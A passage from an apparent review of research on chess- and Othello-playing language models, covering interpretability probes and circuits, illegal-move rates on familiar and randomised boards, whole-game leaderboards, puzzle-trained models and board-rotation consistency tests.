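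A linear probe trained on the activations after layer 5 distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. A second probe, which classified moves as legal or as one of the three kinds of violation, was 77.6% accurate. It did worst on occupied squares, although occupancy seems the easiest of the three conditions to check.

They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activations move between consecutive turns,

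dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖,

where zₜ is the list of 512 activations at move t. The detector compares each step with the usual length at that stage of a game, then compares the average for the four moves beginning at t with the average for the four before. Illegal moves tended to come with shorter steps. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Measuring the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75%.

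The detector did best, at about 76%, on discs that trap nothing, possibly because such a move flips no discs and so changes less of the board. If so, the detector was partly measuring how much the board changed rather than whether the move was legal.

In these detection tests, Cao and colleagues replaced one move in a real game with an illegal one and left the rest of the game unchanged, so the model didn't choose the illegal moves. The results therefore describe the model's activations after it reads an illegal move, but don't explain why it would write one. The researchers leave causal tests to future work.

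### A chess example with invented scores

Suppose a chess model scores each move by adding up its detectors' outputs, then uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. In the position from the f7 example, White has a queen on f3 and a bishop on c4, and Black has a knight on f6. For simplicity, suppose the model considers only `Qxf7`, which is illegal, and `Ne2`, which is legal and sensible.

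One detector responds when the queen and bishop both aim at f7, and raises the score of `Qxf7`. Another responds when a piece blocks the file, and lowers it. Call the total support for the capture a, the total opposition b and the score of `Ne2` m. Then

p(Qxf7) = e^(a−b) / (e^(a−b) + e^m).

All the numbers below are invented. They don't come from any real model.

| Situation | a | b | m | Probability of `Qxf7` |
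|---|---|---|---|---|
| File open, so the capture is mate | 5 | 0 | 3 | 88% |
| File blocked, strong block detector | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2% |
| File blocked, weak block detector | 5 | 3 | 3 | 27% |
| The same, but `Ne2` has less support | 5 | 3 | 1 | 73% |
| Strong block detector, but a second cue for the capture | 10 | 6 | 3 | 73% |

The model chooses the illegal move whenever a − b is greater than m. In the last row, the second cue could be that only the king guards f7, which is true in this position. The model's detector for the blocked file is strong, but the familiar signs of the mate still outweigh it. In the fourth row, the detectors for the capture are the same as in the third, but the model chooses the illegal move because no legal move stands out.

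In the third row, the model never plays the illegal capture under greedy decoding, but plays it about a quarter of the time when sampling. When a is 5 and m is 3, `Ne2` ranks first for any b above 2. The probability of the illegal move drops below 1% only when b reaches about 6.6.

A b of zero could mean that the model has lost track of the knight. It could instead be a case of partial memorisation, where the model has the knight on its internal board but has no detector that connects it with this capture.

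### What Othello cannot show

Othello lacks several conditions that matter in chess. Its discs are all alike, and it has no pins or checks, so a move is never illegal because it exposes a king on the other side of the board. Discs also stay where they are placed, so if B4 appears anywhere in the list of moves, B4 is occupied. The attention heads that feed neuron 421 rely on this. In chess, an earlier `Nf6` doesn't mean a knight is still on f6.

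Chess also requires more of these local rules than Othello. Othello's 1,036 patterns cover every legal move. In chess, queen-like moves alone have 1,456 pairs of starting and destination squares, each with its own path to examine, even before accounting for pins and checks.

The Othello model in these studies also learned from random games, in which every legal move was equally likely, so its training didn't favour any particular capture. These studies can therefore show how narrow detectors combine to produce legal moves, but not how a motif that players use often might override them.

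### Detectors in chess networks

Circuit-level studies of chess have mostly examined networks that receive the whole board. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* comes closest to the invented example. It broke a Leela Chess Zero network into many features and studied a position where White can mate with `Qxh7#`. White's bishop on d3 supports the queen, and Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending the h7 pawn. The network gave the mate a probability of only 28.75%, less than it gave another capture.

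Three features carry information about the bishop's control from d3 to h7. Cutting that link lowered the probability of the mate to 23.35%, and pushing the features to the opposite of their normal strength lowered it to 0.7%. These features support the capture, as the first detector does in the invented example.

The network also has a feature for squares that an enemy rook defends along a rank. It was active on g7 but not on h7, which is correct because the knight blocks the rook. When the researchers copied its activity to h7, as if the rook could defend the pawn, the probability of the mate fell to 9.32%. The network therefore represented a condition of the tactic, and this affected its choice of move.

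The largest effect came from a feature that detects White's own pawns. Switching it off at g2 raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%, although the pawn there doesn't affect whether the move works. The researchers think the network was overvaluing the pawn's protection of its queen. In this one position, irrelevant evidence made the network less likely to play a sound tactic, rather than leading it to replay an unsound one.

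Across many positions, the features that mattered most for the network's two highest-ranked moves overlapped by only about 7%. The network seems to use largely separate evidence for each candidate move, which fits the idea that each move has its own total and these totals compete.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found similar competition between the layers of another Leela network. They examined which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In one puzzle, early layers favoured greedy captures, layer 9 favoured checks, and only the final output gave the correct knight sacrifice. In 8,648 other puzzles, the final output replaced the correct move from a middle layer with a wrong one. The network usually abandoned a sacrifice or another forcing move for a quiet one. Steering it away from safe play recovered the correct move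 in 71.7% of these puzzles.

Late layers can thus correct a crude early preference or override a correct one. The learned habit in these puzzles favoured caution, which doesn't support the idea that networks overuse familiar attacks. But Leela learned from self-play with search, not from human games, and it can't choose an illegal move because its output covers only legal ones.

Maia-3 is closer to a language model in that it imitates human players, at a chosen rating. *Chessformer* reports that many of its features correspond to forks and pins and are most active on the squares involved. *Fork around and find out part 3* examines one of Maia-3's attention heads, which affects only knight moves. The head promotes good knight moves, including forks of the king and queen, and suppresses bad ones. But it suppresses pointless quiet moves almost three times as strongly as bad knight attacks. If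 other parts of the network didn't compensate, Maia-3 would suppress a move that does nothing more strongly than an attack that looks like a fork but fails.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn at rating settings from 700 to 2500. One early head contributed about equally at every rating, while later heads became more important as the rating rose, especially for knight forks. Stronger play may therefore add further checks to an early cue. But Litman chose only forks where the forking piece was adequately defended on its new square, so the experiment doesn't show whether the later heads would reject a fork that fails.

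## Illegal moves in familiar and unfamiliar positions

If a model plays legally by adding up many narrow rules, it should make more illegal moves on boards unlike those it learned from. Leonard Pleiss, Maximilian Schiffer and Robert von Weizsäcker tested whether general language models do this in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. They gave each model the complete position in FEN, so it couldn't make a mistake by forgetting an earlier move, though it could still misread the FEN or misapply the rules.

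### Openings, random moves and random boards

Pleiss and colleagues used 1,500 positions in three equal groups. The most familiar 500 are openings that appear at least 1,000 times each in Lichess's database of master games. They produced 500 less familiar positions by playing ten random legal moves for each side and discarding any result found in the database. They created the last 500 by putting the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, and rejected boards that are impossible under the rules.

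They asked for the best move in both UCI and SAN, with a short reason, and warned the models that an illegal move would count as a failure. An answer with no readable move also counted as illegal. Each model ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and GPT-5 also ran at a moderate one. These are the shares of illegal moves:

| Model | Openings | After random moves | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
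| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT rows are based on the UCI move in each answer, and the other two rows on the SAN move. Over all 1,500 positions, 29.7% of GPT-5's moves with minimal reasoning were illegal in UCI and 33.8% in SAN. Some of the extra SAN errors may be trivial, because the researchers' software rejected ambiguous moves, such as a knight move missing a required file letter. But every GPT model did worst on the random boards in both notations.

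The rules are the same in every position, so a model that had fully learned them should play legal moves just as reliably in unfamiliar positions as in familiar ones. Pleiss and colleagues therefore treat the rise in illegal moves as their strongest evidence that the models rely on familiar configurations. They are more cautious about drawing conclusions from the quality of the legal moves, since good moves may be harder to find in unfamiliar positions.

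"Familiar" here means that an opening is common in a database of games, which isn't quite the same as being familiar to a model in FEN notation. In the Ruy López, one of the most common openings in chess, GPT-3.5 gave an illegal queen move to c8, where Black's own bishop stands. The model's training data probably includes that opening many times as a list of moves, but perhaps rarely as a FEN string.

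FEN may also be harder for the model to read on the random boards. The back rank in an opening is often `rnbqkbnr` or close to it, which the model can recognise as a whole. To find the queen in a rank such as `2R1q1k1`, it has to count two empty squares, a rook and another empty square. A tokeniser may also split unusual strings into less familiar pieces. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test other ways of describing the board. Some of the illegal moves may therefore come from misreading the position rather than failing to apply a rule.

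### Kings in check

The side to move was also in check far more often on the random boards (54.0%) than in the positions after random moves (3.4%) or the openings (0.4%), a difference that has little to do with familiarity. Random placement often leaves a queen, rook or bishop aimed at a king, and the researchers excluded this only for the side that was not about to move. A player in check must get out of check immediately, so most moves that would otherwise be legal are not.

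Suppose a model moves every piece correctly but ignores check, so that nine in ten of its moves while in check are illegal and it makes no other errors. Its rate of illegal moves would be 0.4% in the openings, 3.1% after random moves and 48.6% on the random boards. Gemini 3 Flash's rates were 0.2%, 8.2% and 51.6%. The imaginary model's rate is highest on the random boards because it is in check far more often there, not because it is worse at chess on unfamiliar boards.

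Checks explain much of the rise in illegal moves but not all of it. Depending on the model, boards with a check accounted for 57% to 97% of illegal moves on the random boards. The rate of illegal moves ranged from 0.9% to 87.8% on random boards without a check, and from 21.9% to 99.3% on those with one. Pleiss and colleagues give both figures needed for a fair comparison only for GPT-4o. Without checks, its illegal moves rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% on the random boards. (These figures are for SAN, so they don't match the table above.) That is a rise of 19 percentage points, compared with at least 35 in the full sets. The researchers report that the rate without checks also rose for every other model, though by less than in the full sets.

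They argue that deciding whether a move is legal gets no harder on the random boards. The same fixed procedure does work on every board, but a model that skips a step will play illegal moves much more often when its king is in check. They also cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which expert and novice players had to detect double checks. An unfamiliar notation slowed them down, but their error rates stayed below 1%. This suggests that people still apply the rules when a position looks strange. However, the experiment changed the symbols for the pieces, and nobody has given human players these random boards.

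One of the random boards has White's king in check and a white pawn on b7, one step from promotion. The right move is `Kb6`, after which Black can't stop the pawn. GPT-3.5 answered `b8=Q`, which promotes the pawn but leaves the king in check. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning answered `Nxd4+`, which also leaves the king in check. GPT-4o answered `b7g7+`, which would move the pawn five files sideways.

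GPT-3.5's answer looks a lot like a replayed pattern, but it gives no reason to think that the pawn on b7 caused the error. In the pattern, a pawn on the seventh rank is the cue, making a queen is the usual move, and the missed condition is that White must deal with the check first. Promotion is hardly a tactical motif, but the structure is the same. However, GPT-3.5 wrote an illegal move on 99.3% of the random boards where it was in check, so its move here would almost certainly have been illegal even without the pawn. The pawn may only have determined which illegal move it wrote.

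### Claude's unfinished answers

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of illegal moves on the random boards among the newer models, partly because of how the researchers ran the test. Anthropic's interface requires a limit on the length of an answer, which they set at 1,024 tokens. On 200 of the 500 random boards, Claude reasoned in prose instead of giving the requested output and reached the limit. These cut-off answers counted as illegal unless they already contained a legal move. Claude was cut off in this way only once after random moves and never in the openings.

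Without these answers, Claude's illegal-move rate falls from 72.0% to 54.3% on the random boards and from 17.0% to 16.8% after random moves, and it stays at 2.2% in the openings. The 300 remaining random boards aren't a fair sample, because Claude may have written longer answers when the position was difficult, but they do give a lower bound. Claude made about 163 illegal moves on them, so even if it would have found a legal move in every unfinished answer, its rate over all 500 boards would be 32.6%, still nearly double its rate after random moves.

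Claude gave illegal answers on 360 of the 500 boards (72.0%), but only 270 boards had a check. At least 90 of the illegal answers therefore came from the 230 boards without one, a rate of at least 39%.

Each bound removes only one of the two problems. All 163 illegal moves in the finished answers could have come from boards with a check, and all 90 illegal answers without a check could have been unfinished. Checks and the token limit together could therefore explain the whole difference for Claude. This doubt doesn't apply to GPT-4o, since only 0.07% of its answers lacked a properly written move. Its rise from 32.7% to 51.7% is better evidence that unfamiliar boards themselves lead to illegal moves.

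### More reasoning

When allowed to reason at the moderate setting, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in the openings or after random moves, and its rate on the random boards fell from 65.0% to 12.4%. It used many more tokens on the harder boards: about 3,400 for an average opening, 11,800 after random moves and 17,000 on a random board.

Nearly all the remaining illegal moves came in positions with a check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made an illegal move on 21.9% of the random boards where it was in check. The lowest rate Pleiss and colleagues report for random boards without a check is 0.9%, and only this version of GPT-5 made few enough illegal moves in total to fit that figure. These rates work out to about 59 illegal moves in check and 2 otherwise. With time to reason, the model could evidently read a random board and move the pieces correctly, but it still failed to answer about one check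 in five with a legal move.

The researchers suspect that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored, because the relative improvement in move quality per token shrank as the positions became less familiar. The results for legality don't fit this idea very well. Reasoning removed about four-fifths of GPT-5's illegal moves on boards it had almost certainly never seen, where it would have had little to retrieve.

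If models write illegal moves because they act on a familiar cue, reasoning should help, because it lets them check the conditions before answering. But reasoning could also help by letting a model read the FEN more carefully. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to check whether GPT-5 first proposed an illegal move in its reasoning and then rejected it. Pleiss and colleagues leave this for later work.

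### A model trained only on positions

Mészáros and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion with the chess model described earlier. That model has only 270 million parameters but chose legal moves in 99.6% of its unfamiliar puzzles and on 90.2% of its most extreme boards. Both studies describe positions in FEN, but they have little else in common:

| | General language models | Chess model |
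|---|---|---|
| Input | FEN inside a written request | FEN only, in 77 tokens |
| Output | A UCI move, a SAN move and a short reason | One of 1,968 UCI moves |
| Training | Large amounts of mostly undisclosed text | About 525 million positions, each with Stockfish's best move |
| Unfamiliar tests | Random moves, and pieces on random squares | Positions after promotion, shuffled starting positions and boards full of knights |

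The chess model went through its training positions almost five times, always in the same format and with a single move as the answer. A general model has probably had far less training in producing a legal move from a FEN, so the chess model's success doesn't show that a general model has learned the rules equally well.

The unfamiliar puzzles come from real games, and most of the board may look ordinary apart from the promoted pieces. In other positions from real games, the model's moves were legal 97.2% of the time when one side had more pieces of some type than at the start of a game, and 97.6% of the time when one side had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

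On the most extreme boards, White has a king, two to four rooks and as many as 15 knights, while Black has only a king. These boards look bizarre, but a lone king can't give check or pin anything, so the model never has to respond to a check. Having to do so caused most of the illegal moves on the random boards of Pleiss and colleagues. The 9.8% of moves that were illegal on the extreme boards must have broken simpler rules, for instance by landing on another white piece.

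The shuffled starting positions come from Chess960, a variant that rearranges the pieces behind the pawns before the game begins. The model's first move was legal in 96.45% of the 959 unfamiliar arrangements. This is a weak test of whether the model reads the board, because the pawns are on their usual squares in every arrangement, so moving one forward is always legal. The model played `d2d4` or `c2c4` in 695 of the positions, and other pawn moves in 156.

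Mészáros and colleagues also report 74 knight moves, which leaves 34 positions, exactly the number of illegal moves. If none of those was a strange pawn move, about a third of the model's moves with other pieces were illegal (34 of 108). The paper doesn't list the illegal moves, but the model may sometimes have replayed an opening move by moving a knight from g1 or b1 when the shuffle had put a different piece there. The 96.45% figure depends heavily on two pawn moves that the model could have chosen without using the arrangement of the back rank.

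In whole games of ordinary chess, 99.92% of the model's moves were legal. The researchers suggest that the few illegal moves may have come after promotions, which produced 0.29% of the positions it faced. But promotions probably explain only a small part. To explain all of the illegal moves, the model would have had to make one in more than a quarter of those positions, and it did so in less than 3% of similar positions in the separate tests. It probably also makes a rare illegal move in familiar positions, perhaps one in well over a thousand, which a test on 1,000 positions could easily miss. In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, 95.96% of its moves were still legal.

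In both studies, the last illegal moves to disappear are those that leave the player's own king under attack. The chess model's only illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles were with pinned pieces, and GPT-5 with moderate reasoning failed almost only when it was in check. As with the pins discussed earlier, this could be because the rule against such moves matters less often than other rules or because violations are harder to detect.

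Neither team has tested its models on the other's boards. Pleiss and colleagues suggest giving their random boards to chess models trained on positions, which would show how much of the difference comes from training and how much from the tests.

### Whole games in 2026

Random boards never occur in play, so tests on them don't measure how often a model makes illegal moves in a real game. The best recent figures come from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard where models play engines and one another. At each turn, the model receives the FEN, a text diagram of the board, and the moves so far, and answers in UCI notation. It gets a second try after an illegal move and loses the game if the second move is also illegal. The leaderboard reports how many moves were legal on the first try.

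It includes three of the models above at similarly low reasoning settings, so the rates of illegal moves can be put side by side:

| Model, with little or no reasoning | Openings | After random moves | Random boards | Whole games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 6.6% |

In all three cases, the rate for whole games lies between the rates for openings and for positions after random moves. This makes sense if games start in familiar positions and move into less familiar ones. In 50 games that Pleiss and colleagues simulated with strong engine moves, new positions were common after about move nine, and positions were least likely to be in the database around move 30. The Spectator similarly observed that the openings in a tournament between language models often made sense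 and that the serious errors came later. The comparison of rates is rough because the leaderboard's prompts contain more information and its figure for Claude comes from nine games.

The newest models do much better when they reason. These are their results as of November 2026:

| Model and reasoning setting | Legal on the first try | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 100.0% | 6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, medium | 99.8% | 36 |
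| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 99.8% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 99.5% | 61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 98.7% | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 98.2% | 11 |

Small error rates add up over a game. If a model makes 40 moves and its errors are independent, a legal-move rate of 99.5% gives it an 18% chance of at least one illegal attempt, and a rate of 98.2% gives it a 52% chance. Most of these models played so few games that the differences between them may be due to chance.

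The leaderboard also supports the finding that reasoning reduces illegal moves. GPT-5's share of legal moves rose from 91.9% at the minimal reasoning setting to 100% at the medium one. Gemini 3 Flash's share rose from 92.4% to 94.6%, 97.9% and 98.3% as its reasoning setting increased. But more reasoning doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 improved from 93.1% without reasoning to 98.0% with a little, then fell to 96.8% at the highest setting.

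GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the old model that Carlini connected to Lichess, does as well as most newer models. It made legal moves 99.6% of the time over 118 games, and it does no separate reasoning before it answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, a chat model from the same family, managed only 47.8%. A model therefore doesn't have to be recent or check each move at length to play legally in almost all ordinary positions.

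It also doesn't show that a model would apply the rules in every position. With minimal reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash's first try was legal 92.4% of the time in whole games and less than half the time on the random boards. Pleiss and colleagues tested no model released after February 2026, so their results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon would respond legally to a check on a random board.

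## Legal moves that are tactically wrong

The newest models rarely make illegal moves when playing whole games, so most of their mistakes are probably legal but bad moves. A model needs to know the position and the rules to play a legal move, and it also needs to know what the opponent can do next to play a sound one.

### What the opponent can reply

Ethan Tang of Arizona State University gives a small example in *Generalization or Memorization?*. Black is to move in this position:

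`3r4/6Rp/pk6/1p3B2/5N2/P3pbP1/1P5P/4K3 b - - 3 36`

Black can play `Rd1#`. The bishop on f3 protects the rook on d1, and Black's rook, bishop and e3 pawn cover every square White's king could move to. A language model answered `f3e2` instead. That move is legal, but it gives up the mate and lets White's king or knight take the bishop.

If White's bishop is on c2 instead of f5, `Rd1+` is still legal, and the open d-file, the pawn and the black bishop are unchanged. But White replies `Bxd1`, and Black loses a rook.

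Let L(s) be the set of legal moves in position s, and s·m the position after the move m. The move is legal if m ∈ L(s), which depends only on the current position. Let F(m, s, n) mean that m forces mate in at most n moves. For n greater than 1, and leaving stalemate aside,

F(m, s, n) ⇔ for every r ∈ L(s·m) there is an m′ ∈ L(s·m·r) such that F(m′, s·m·r, n − 1).

If the opponent has 30 legal replies, the attacker needs a winning answer to each, and missing one can make an apparent mate a blunder. A model that misjudges which replies are legal will therefore also misjudge whether the tactic is sound.

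In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Zhenwei Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 900 Lichess puzzles. Each prompt listed the pieces and every legal move, which largely removed legality from the problem. GPT-5 still got only 31% of first moves right on expert puzzles, compared with 95% on beginner ones. Overall, it got 76.7% right and wrote about 12,200 tokens per puzzle, while GPT-5-chat got 38.3% right with about 900 tokens. We would expect this gap if finding sound moves takes calculation, although the two models may differ in other ways.

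The Lichess blog post *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?* summarises a similar pattern in the results of *ChessQA*. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 97% on rules, 84% on recognising motifs and 77% on short tactics, but these categories use different kinds of question, so their scores are only roughly comparable. The post also reports GPT-5's results on the random boards of *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, which remove most familiar patterns. Even with moderate reasoning, the model's average loss was about three pawns per move, counting an illegal move as ten pawns.

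### When the familiar move is enough

A model doesn't have to calculate when the familiar move usually works, as it nearly always does in puzzles. A puzzle has one best move, which typically brings a decisive advantage, so puzzle collections leave out most positions where a tactic looks right but fails.

In the earlier invented case, a cue appears in 1,000 game positions and the tactic works in 900 of them. All 900 could become puzzles. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 exceptions contain another winning move and so also qualify. The puzzle collection then has 910 positions with the cue, and the familiar move is right in 98.9% of them. A model that plays the familiar move whenever the cue appears would be wrong in 10% of the game positions but about 1% of the puzzles.

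Puzzles include few exceptions, where a motif's cue is present but its usual move fails. A model trained on puzzles might see 10 exceptions instead of 100, so it would be less likely to learn the conditions the move depends on. Test puzzles also have few exceptions, which makes it hard to tell from a puzzle score whether a model has learned the whole motif or only its cue and move.

### KinGPT

Ethan Tang trained a language model called KinGPT on nothing but chess positions and the best move in each. It has 25 million parameters, reads one character at a time and answers without writing out any analysis. He made three versions and tested them on 300 Lichess puzzles, with 100 each of mate in one, two and three moves:

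| Version | Training positions | Legal moves | Correct moves | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker | 13,341,057 from puzzles | 98.5% | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| Beaver | 54,681 from games Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself | 28.3% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Chimera | Both sets | 99.5% | 84.6% | 74.5% |

A move counted as correct if it matched the Lichess solution or if Stockfish confirmed that it brought mate closer. To solve a puzzle, the model had to get every move right. Each of the 300 puzzles ends with a mate in one, so half of the 600 positions require no planning beyond the next move.

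The figures in the last two columns are midpoints of 99% confidence intervals, which is why Stockfish's perfect play appears in the paper as 99.5%. Converting the midpoints back to counts shows that Chimera found about 510 of the 600 moves and wrote 3 illegal ones, so about 87 of its 90 failures were legal moves. Some of these may have been slower wins rather than blunders.

KinGPT did far better than ChessGPT-Base, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on games, puzzles and chess websites. On the same puzzles, 83.7% of ChessGPT-Base's moves were legal and 27.9% were correct.

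### Does a high score show pattern-matching?

Ethan Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the impressive scores of chess-trained language models. He argues that a tiny model trained only on puzzles can beat much larger ones, so a high score can't be evidence of a deeper understanding of chess.

KinGPT's results show that a model can solve many puzzles without general language training or written reasoning, but not how KinGPT finds its moves. Even if it does match patterns, another model could get the same score by a different method.

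KinGPT, with 25 million parameters, may be large enough to represent the board. The smaller version of Karvonen's Chess-GPT is the same size, and a probe could read nearly the whole board from its activations. KinGPT also can't have looked up the answers, because the training data excluded every test position. Solving new positions is a form of generalisation, though it may be a narrow one. Some test positions may differ from a training position only by a pawn in a corner, and the KinGPT paper doesn't report how close the nearest ones were. It also reports no test of KinGPT on ordinary games, or on positions where a familiar tactic fails.

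The Beaver version doesn't establish that KinGPT's skill depends entirely on having seen puzzles, because its training data differed from Woodpecker's in amount as well as kind. Woodpecker had about 244 times as many positions. If each example takes about 70 characters, the reported training lengths amount to about 500 passes through the data for Woodpecker and 6,500 for Beaver, so Beaver may have memorised its training set and learned little else.

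Only 28.3% of Beaver's moves were legal. It hadn't learned the rules, so we can't infer much about its tactics from its 2.2% result. Mészáros and colleagues' model, trained on about 525 million positions, almost always played legal moves. Training Woodpecker on only 54,681 puzzles would show how much of Beaver's failure is due to too little data.

### Motif by motif

Ethan Tang also compared Chimera with C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that Tang and colleagues built, which writes a short analysis before each move. To train it, they gave Gemini 3 Flash the solutions to about 40,000 puzzles and asked it to explain them as if it were discovering the answers. They trained C1-4B first on these explanations and then on about 40,000 other puzzles, rewarding it whenever it found the best move.

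Across 20 puzzle themes, Chimera chose the right first move 70.3% of the time and C1-4B 53.6%. The table gives plain shares for some of the themes, worked back from the interval midpoints in the paper:

| Theme | KinGPT-Chimera | C1-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Back-rank mate | 94% | 84% |
| Mate in one | 87% | 64% |
| Mate in two | 85% | 56% |
| Deflection (forcing a defender away) | 73% | 36% |
| Fork | 66% | 36% |
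| Pin | 62% | 28% |
| Advanced pawn | 61% | 64% |
| Sacrifice | 56% | 60% |
| Trapped piece | 48% | 4% |

The two models were tested on different puzzles. Chimera had 100 per theme, while C1-4B's figures come from its own paper, which used 25 per theme. With so few puzzles, the results for single themes are imprecise, and the two models' 99% intervals overlap for every theme except trapped pieces. If the two sets were equally hard, the overall lead is too large to be due to chance in the choice of puzzles.

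C1-4B also received a list of the legal moves, which should have helped it, while KinGPT did not. But Chimera trained on about 167 times as many positions as there were in the two sets of puzzles used for C1-4B. After the first stage of training, C1-4B's accuracy rose with the amount of data, from 19.3% with 8,000 puzzles to 29.7% with 16,000 and 40.9% with 39,000. KinGPT's lead may therefore reflect its larger collection of puzzles more than any difference in how the two models choose moves.

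Chimera did best on back-rank mates, which tend to look alike, and worst on trapped pieces, where a solver has to check every escape square. A model that relied on stored motifs would show this pattern, but so would one that calculated a little, because trapped pieces require more calculation.

### Naming a motif

Models sometimes name the tactic they are using when they explain a move, so their explanations may offer another way to check whether familiar ideas lead to correct moves. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1-mini solved 200 Lichess endgame puzzles and explained its moves. Parfenova then removed the moves from the explanations and asked a model to guess them from the position and the remaining text.

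In pawn endings, the guess matched GPT-4.1-mini's move 54.8% of the time when the explanation mentioned an idea typical of these endings, such as a passed pawn, and 25.9% of the time when it didn't. But the move was correct 14.0% of the time with such a mention and 11.1% without one. In rook endings, the guess also matched more often with a mention (52.0% against 40.0%), but the move was correct less often (9.2% against 14.3%).

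Motif language thus tended to accompany a recognisable move but had little association with a correct one. The accuracy figures work out to very few correct answers, about 16 in the pawn endings and 17 in the rook endings. They also don't show that the motif led to the move, because the model could have chosen the move first and then found a familiar justification for it.

In a separate test, Parfenova gave Qwen2.5-32B explanations taken from other puzzles and measured how it ranked every legal move. With brief explanations, the model ranked the correct move in its top three in 26% of positions, compared with 42% when it saw only the position. Irrelevant explanations can therefore make a model rank a good move lower, even when every option is legal.

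### What a move checker adds

If a model lacks the knowledge to reject a bad move, a program can reject it instead. Ethan Tang tested LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes a move and a checker accepts or rejects it. The first part of the checker checks that the move is legal, and the second uses Stockfish to see whether it brings mate closer. After a rejection, the model gets feedback and tries again, up to ten tries in all.

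In one example, a model proposed `Rxc7`. The checker's list of legal moves shows that White's queen on c3 could move to c7, but the rook on c1 could not because the queen blocked it.

These are the results for ChessGPT-Base and for RedPajama, the general model from which its developers built it:

| | One try | Ten unchecked tries | Up to ten tries with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama, legal | 19.3% | 50.8% | 95.3% |
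| RedPajama, correct | 1.2% | 2.0% | 21.2% |
| ChessGPT-Base, legal | 83.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| ChessGPT-Base, correct | 27.9% | 58.7% | 33.8% |

For unchecked tries, a position counts as a success if any of the ten answers was legal or correct. Extra tries alone raise RedPajama's legality from 19.3% to 50.8%, and feedback accounts for the rest of the rise to 95.3%. If each try had an independent 19.3% chance of being legal, ten tries would have produced a legal move in 88% of positions, so RedPajama evidently kept failing in the same positions.

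The feedback also lists the legal moves, so RedPajama can succeed by copying one. That is useful in practice, but it doesn't mean the model learned to apply the rules.

RedPajama's correct moves also give no sign that it could distinguish good moves from bad ones. In the position where Black can play `Rd1#`, the checker's feedback included the fact that there was a mate in one and a list of the 32 other legal moves. A program that picked one of these at random on each of the nine remaining tries would find the mate about 25% of the time. RedPajama's 21.2% over all positions is no better than that.

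ChessGPT-Base has a different weakness. Its share of correct moves doubled when it had ten unchecked tries, so the right move was often among those it generated but not its first choice. A model that stores several motifs but cannot calculate which one works would produce this result, but so would one that calculates unreliably. The checker helped much less than the unchecked tries did. Ethan Tang suggests that a specialised model has less to gain from a checker, but the long lists of moves in the feedback may also have disrupted its answers.

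When the prompt stated that a mate existed and how many moves away it was, ChessGPT-Base's accuracy on a single try rose only from 27.9% to 30.5%, which is within the margin of error.

### Turning the board

The rotation test of Hu and colleagues, described earlier, belongs to a wider study of geometric stability, first released in December 2025. Not every change to the board preserves a position's value, mainly because pawns move in only one direction and castling depends on where the king and rooks started:

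| Change to the board | When it preserves the value |
|---|---|
| Swap the colours, flip the board top to bottom and change the side to move | Always, but the score from White's side changes sign |
| Mirror the board left to right | When neither side can castle |
| Rotate by 180 degrees | When there are no pawns and neither side can castle |
| Rotate by 90 degrees | When there are no pawns and neither side can castle |

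The rotated positions, which the researchers generated by playing random legal moves, had no pawns because rotation doesn't preserve how pawns move. A 180-degree rotation would take a white pawn from e7, one step from promotion, back to d2. After a 90-degree rotation, pawns would have to move sideways.

The researchers asked six models to score each position in centipawns before and after a change. The first three columns give the average gap between the two scores in the December 2025 version, and the last gives the average gap between the model's scores and Stockfish's:

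| Model | Rotation | Mirror | Colour swap | Gap from Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 627 | 196 | 199 | 330 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 726 | 95 | 368 | 394 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 855 | 747 | 777 | 595 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 997 | 235 | 254 | 443 |
| Grok 4-1-Fast | 1,047 | 517 | 786 | 736 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2,531 | 181 | 217 | 362 |

All six models were least consistent when positions were rotated, where even the smallest average gap was worth more than a rook. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models, especially GPT-5.1, rely on familiar strings of text. GPT-5.1 came close to Stockfish on ordinary positions but had by far the largest gap after a rotation.

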